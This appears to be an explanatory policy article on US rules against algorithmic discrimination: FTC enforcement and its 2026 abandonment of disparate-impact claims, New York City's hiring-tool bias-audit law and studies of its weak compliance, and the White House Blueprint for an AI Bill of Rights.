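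These were privacy cases that punished companies for how they had obtained data, and an unbiased model built with photos obtained the same way would also have had to be deleted. The Regulatory Review's *Fighting Discrimination from Unfair Algorithms* (2023) accordingly treated privacy enforcement and action against algorithmic discrimination as separate efforts. The FTC combined the two that December in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the chain's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built with them.

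Deletion became a normal FTC demand when a company had trained a model on data it should not have had, but "standard" is still too strong a word, because the agency brought few such cases and its priorities changed with its leadership. In March 2026 its consumer protection director reviewed its recent children's privacy and AI cases in Mufarrige (2026), *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, and did not mention model deletion. One speech is weak evidence that the FTC has given up the remedy, but it does suggest that the agency no longer wants to publicize it.

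### The FTC changes its mind about bias

President Trump fired Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025. A court order let her return to the building for a few days that July, until another ruling reversed it, as she recounted in Axios' *Why Rebecca Slaughter is determined to go back to the FTC* (2025). The FTC has five seats, but only two commissioners voted on its 2026 AI and discrimination policies.

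The new leadership, under Andrew Ferguson, kept bringing deception cases about AI. The FTC accused Workado, for example, of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98.3 percent accurate when its own tests had found 53.2 percent accuracy on non-academic writing. Jillson had warned about this kind of exaggeration in 2021, and Mufarrige thanked her for help with his speech.

Unfairness claims fared worse, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. Mufarrige said the original complaint had not shown a likely injury and had ignored the obvious benefits of AI. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* read the decision as a sign that the agency would require evidence of harm before calling an AI product unfair.

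The same month, Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that directed the FTC, among other things, to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, and that a company may be deceiving them if it distorts a system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. It named Colorado's AI law as one that appeared to force companies to do this. The FTC also argued that the federal ban overrides a state law if obeying that law means deceiving customers.

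Five years earlier, the FTC had told companies to look for bias in their models. Now a company that corrected a model's results to reduce a gap between racial groups might have to worry that the FTC would call the correction deceptive.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They said that the FTC had cited no case of a consumer being deceived because a company was following an AI law, and that surveys show widespread distrust of AI. They also described a tenant-screening program that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. They argued that, under the FTC's theory, a company that tried to fix the program could be guilty of deception.

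That example is a good one because the correction would make the program more accurate. If two applicants are equally likely to pay their rent, a program that accepts only the white one makes an error. The FTC's argument is stronger where a correction moves a prediction away from what the evidence supports and the company hides this from customers. Even then, it is the hiding that deceives customers, so a company could presumably obey both a state law and Section 5 by telling them what it had changed. The claim that the two laws conflict therefore looks weak.

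Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* went too far in warning that the FTC could punish a company because its model included information about slavery. The FTC's announcement was about distorted answers, and accurate history is not a distortion, though the word "ideological" is vague enough to make companies nervous.

The public had until 31 July 2026 to comment. Free Press still called the policy a proposal after the FTC's next statement, in August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

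### The August statement on disparate impact

The FTC's statement of 7 August 2026 is final. The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under Section 5 or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also dropped its position that discrimination can be an unfair practice under Section 5, a change that Consumer Finance Monitor considered just as significant. The FTC wrote that its earlier claims had exceeded its legal powers because Section 5 "contains no antidiscrimination cause of action".

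The FTC had brought those claims mainly against car dealers accused of charging Black or Latino customers more, and it has now loosened some of the resulting obligations. MyChesCo's *FTC Rejects Disparate-Impact Claims Under Consumer Law* named the dealers Napleton and Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter, a third dealer. The cases relied on the theory that Slaughter had wanted to use against algorithms, though they were not about AI.

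Ferguson's objection was partly constitutional. In a statement quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims*, he said disparate-impact claims "impose liability for discrimination without any evidence that anyone intended to discriminate". He argued that they push businesses to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The FTC added that the theory had no obvious limit, because almost any policy affects different groups differently. It also said that Congress would have been explicit if it had wanted the agency to have this power.

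On credit, the FTC could also cite other parts of the government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 rejecting disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). In June, the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) told the FTC that the Act creates no such liability, because its wording concerns a lender's state of mind, not the consequences of the lender's actions.

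Free Press replied that the credit law does allow such claims and that racial gaps in credit scores are just what the FTC should investigate. Its better argument is that few developers design an AI model to discriminate, and that most biased models pick up their bias from data or careless design. The FTC will still pursue lenders who intentionally treat people differently because of race or sex, but there will rarely be proof of intent when a model has become biased without anyone designing it to be.

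The FTC has a stronger argument about the text of Section 5, which does not mention discrimination. But the three conditions for unfairness don't mention intent either, and a face-recognition system that gets innocent shoppers thrown out of a store injures them whatever their race. The FTC could presumably still bring a case like Rite Aid's by counting the injuries to everyone the system wrongly accused. It would have more difficulty bringing a case over a model whose only fault is that it treats one group worse than another.

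The August statement is the agency's reading of the law, not a court ruling, so a later commission could reverse it. For now, a developer that falsely promises "100% unbiased hiring decisions" still risks an FTC case. If it sells the same software without making any such promise, the FTC will not sue it under Section 5 for the bias.

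## New York City's hiring-audit law and the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Searches turn up no Protocol article on New York City's hiring-software law, although the City Council passed it on 10 November 2021, a few weeks after Kate Kaye joined the site to cover AI. The law says that employers who screen applicants with certain software must have an outsider test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants that they use it. The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released in October 2022, covered far more kinds of software and harm.

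### What New York requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, defined as software that scores or ranks job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The law applies to promotions as well as hiring, and it includes software that only sorts résumés at the start, with people making the final choice. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer who searches a résumé database for people to invite has no duties under the law, because those people have not yet applied.

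The department that enforces the law defined "substantially assists" in its final rule in April 2023. Software counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies to an employer that bases its decisions 40 percent on a program's score, 30 percent on a work sample and 30 percent on references. It would not apply if the employer weighed the three equally, even though the program would be the same and make the same mistakes.

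The yearly test, called a bias audit, checks whether a tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. The auditor can't have helped build or use the software, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can arrange one audit for many customers to share, but the employer is responsible for making sure the audit was done.

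Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the software and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires it to agree. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

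### How an audit measures bias

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a program picks 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interviews. The men's selection rate is 0.40 and the women's is 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose program has a ratio of 0.75 can publish the ratio and keep using the program, although a rejected applicant might use the published figure in a discrimination case. News reports often missed that the law has no minimum. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, wrote that employers would need an audit showing that their tools "won't discriminate".

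If the software scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score for the whole group and compares the shares of men and women who score above it. This can miss a large gap among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men. An employer who interviewed only those ten candidates would see no women.

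Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race. In the department's worked example, women do nearly as well as men, with a ratio of 0.98, but Native American women have a ratio of only 0.79 compared with white men. The rule lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so they could leave out this result, since only 17 of the example's 2,571 applicants are Native American women. The exception is sensible because selecting one more of the 17 would have raised their ratio to 0.90, but it also means that the smallest groups may not benefit from the audit.

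### Supporters and critics

The main argument for the law was that applicants rarely knew employers were using software to assess them. According to NYU Tandon's *New York City to require bias audits of AI-type HR technology*, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said the law supported informed consent, which had been "utterly lacking". She accepted some of the criticism but thought the law would make people work out how to audit such tools in practice.

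Insurance Journal (2021) reported that HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, welcomed the bill, and that the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce did not expect it to burden employers. HireVue's support is weak evidence that the law was strict enough, because HireVue's customers must get the audits and no audit result can force them to stop using a product.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex. An employer could pass the audit with software that rejects most applicants over 50 or marks down people whose disability affects how they speak on video. In *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (2021), the group reported that the council had weakened the bill in private at the last minute. The group's chief executive, Alexandra Givens, said that the loose standard gave vendors a "fig leaf"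 for risky products. Ben Winters of EPIC told Popular Science that he had no hope the law would "give us any information" (*NYC will require audits of AI hiring tools for bias*).

The objection that the law leaves out some groups is hard to answer. Many employers already collect data on race and sex for federal reports but have much less on disability, which is a practical reason to leave disability out. That reason does not explain why the council left out age, since employers usually know an applicant's age or can work it out.

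### What researchers found

Winters was close to right about the information. In the first months of enforcement, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that theirs did not "substantially assist" anyone. Others may have emailed their notices or posted their audits where the students did not find them. Some probably did break the law, but an outsider can't tell which ones. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

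They also pointed out that an employer may have good financial reasons not to publish an audit. They put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. So the published audits may come mostly from employers with favorable results. In the reports the students found, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring software is mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with worse ratios didn't publish them.

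Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors and disagreed about who should count as an auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, and some of the researchers were connected with groups that had commented on the city's draft rules. Still, the interviewees' accounts of the definition are consistent with the low number of audits.

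In *Auditing the Audits*, a larger study of the audits themselves, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. The audits came from only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against biased hiring software, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

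The most worrying finding by Gerchick and colleagues was that many of the audited tools could fall below the four-fifths mark once applicants who did not state their race or sex were taken into account. Suppose a program selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants left the question blank. If those applicants were 50 men and 50 women, and the program selected 25 of the men but only 10 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.71. The audit would still report 0.90, along with the number of people it had left out. City rules forbid auditors to guess the missing details, which protects applicants from software that infers race from a name but keeps these applicants out of the reported ratio.

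### Enforcement, and laws elsewhere

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The violations were unproven, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to differences of judgment.

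The city relied heavily on complaints. The department asks complainants for the software's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know any of that, so employers who hide their software well are less likely to face a complaint. According to DiNapoli's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had disclosed nothing.

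The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how these tools affect employees. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI office inside the department to take complaints about hiring, housing, credit and city services, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

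Other governments were working on their own rules in 2021 and 2022. Illinois already required consent before AI analyzed a video interview, and Maryland required it for face recognition in interviews. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* also discussed a California bill and a draft from the attorney general of Washington, D.C. The D.C. draft was much broader than New York's law because it would have banned discriminatory algorithms in housing, credit and education as well as hiring. The D.C. Council did not pass it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Its legislators later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. President Trump's December 2025 executive order targeted the law.

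### The Blueprint and Protocol's op-ed

On 10 October 2022, six days after the Blueprint's release, Protocol published an op-ed about it by Caitriona Fitzgerald and Ben Winters of EPIC, *The White House can build on its AI Bill of Rights blueprint today*. Searches turn up no Protocol news story on the subject. In an analysis published the next day, Winters (2022) wrote that the op-ed set out specific ways for the White House to put the Blueprint's principles into effect. He also listed passages from the Blueprint that he thought companies, agencies and legislators could act on, such as its advice not to sell sensitive data, and promised that EPIC would keep pushing for laws.

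The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective. They should not discriminate. People should have control over their data. They should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result. They should also be able to turn to a human where appropriate. The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, whether or not it uses AI.

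Alondra Nelson, the official who led the work on the Blueprint, used hiring as an example when she presented it (*Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering*, 2022). Under the Blueprint, the developer of the program that picked 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women should have tested it before release and been prepared not to release it. The tests should also have looked for discrimination by age, disability and pregnancy. A rejected woman should be able to learn how the program contributed to the decision and ask a person to reconsider it. Of these protections, New York's law gives her only some advance notice.

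The White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is non-binding guidance, so people cannot enforce its principles. Its disclaimer goes further than usual, stating that the document "does not constitute U.S. government policy", does not change the interpretation of existing law, and creates no rights enforceable against the government. It also says the principles may not always suit law enforcement, where telling people about a system could reveal police methods.

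Civil-rights groups mostly welcomed the Blueprint. The Algorithmic Justice League called it "an encouraging step", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, which collected the reactions. Upturn also applauded the Blueprint but worried that its disclaimer gave police and national-security agencies softer rules. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs". Other critics thought that warning against "continuous" and "unchecked" surveillance made the remaining kinds sound acceptable. Khari Johnson of Wired, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022), complained that the document had "no power over the large tech companies".

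Business groups disagreed about the Blueprint. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that it could "handcuff" American competitiveness, WRAL TechWire reported. Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, said the White House was "right to focus on" data that makes it harder for people to find jobs or housing. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022) described the document to its members, who are human-resources executives, as a step back from the bill of rights the White House had originally called for. Because the Blueprint isn't binding, the US Chamber's warning makes sense only as a worry about the rules that might follow.

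### From advice to federal rules, and back

Some rules followed, but they applied to the government itself. With the Blueprint, the White House announced more than a dozen actions by federal agencies, including new policies for buying AI and stricter enforcement of rules on reporting surveillance of workers who organize. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* described real progress in areas such as finance, health care and hiring, but argued that the administration had missed early opportunities elsewhere.

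In August 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) and its allies urged the White House to base a planned executive order on AI on the Blueprint. President Biden signed the order that October, and ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) traced how it extended the earlier principles. The most concrete result was the Office of Management and Budget's March 2024 guidance to federal agencies on AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to test these systems, look for and reduce discrimination, notify people the systems had harmed and give them a way to reach a human reviewer. An agency that could not do this by December 2024 generally had to stop using the system. The guidance made much of the Blueprint mandatory for agencies, in similar wording, but private employers still had no new duties.

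Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the budget office replaced its instructions to agencies that April. Agencies must still test what the office now calls "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, keep people in charge of it and offer appeals, so a fair part of the Blueprint's advice on safety and human review survived. The new instructions dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint had never been policy, so it did not need to be repealed, and it remains on the archived website of the Biden White House.

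Another Trump order from April 2025 affects New York's audits more directly, because it told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. New York had set no pass mark and left other discrimination laws to deal with bad results. Federal investigators are now much less likely to take an interest in a ratio of 0.75. If the woman the program rejected finds out that a program was used, she can still sue the employer or complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights.
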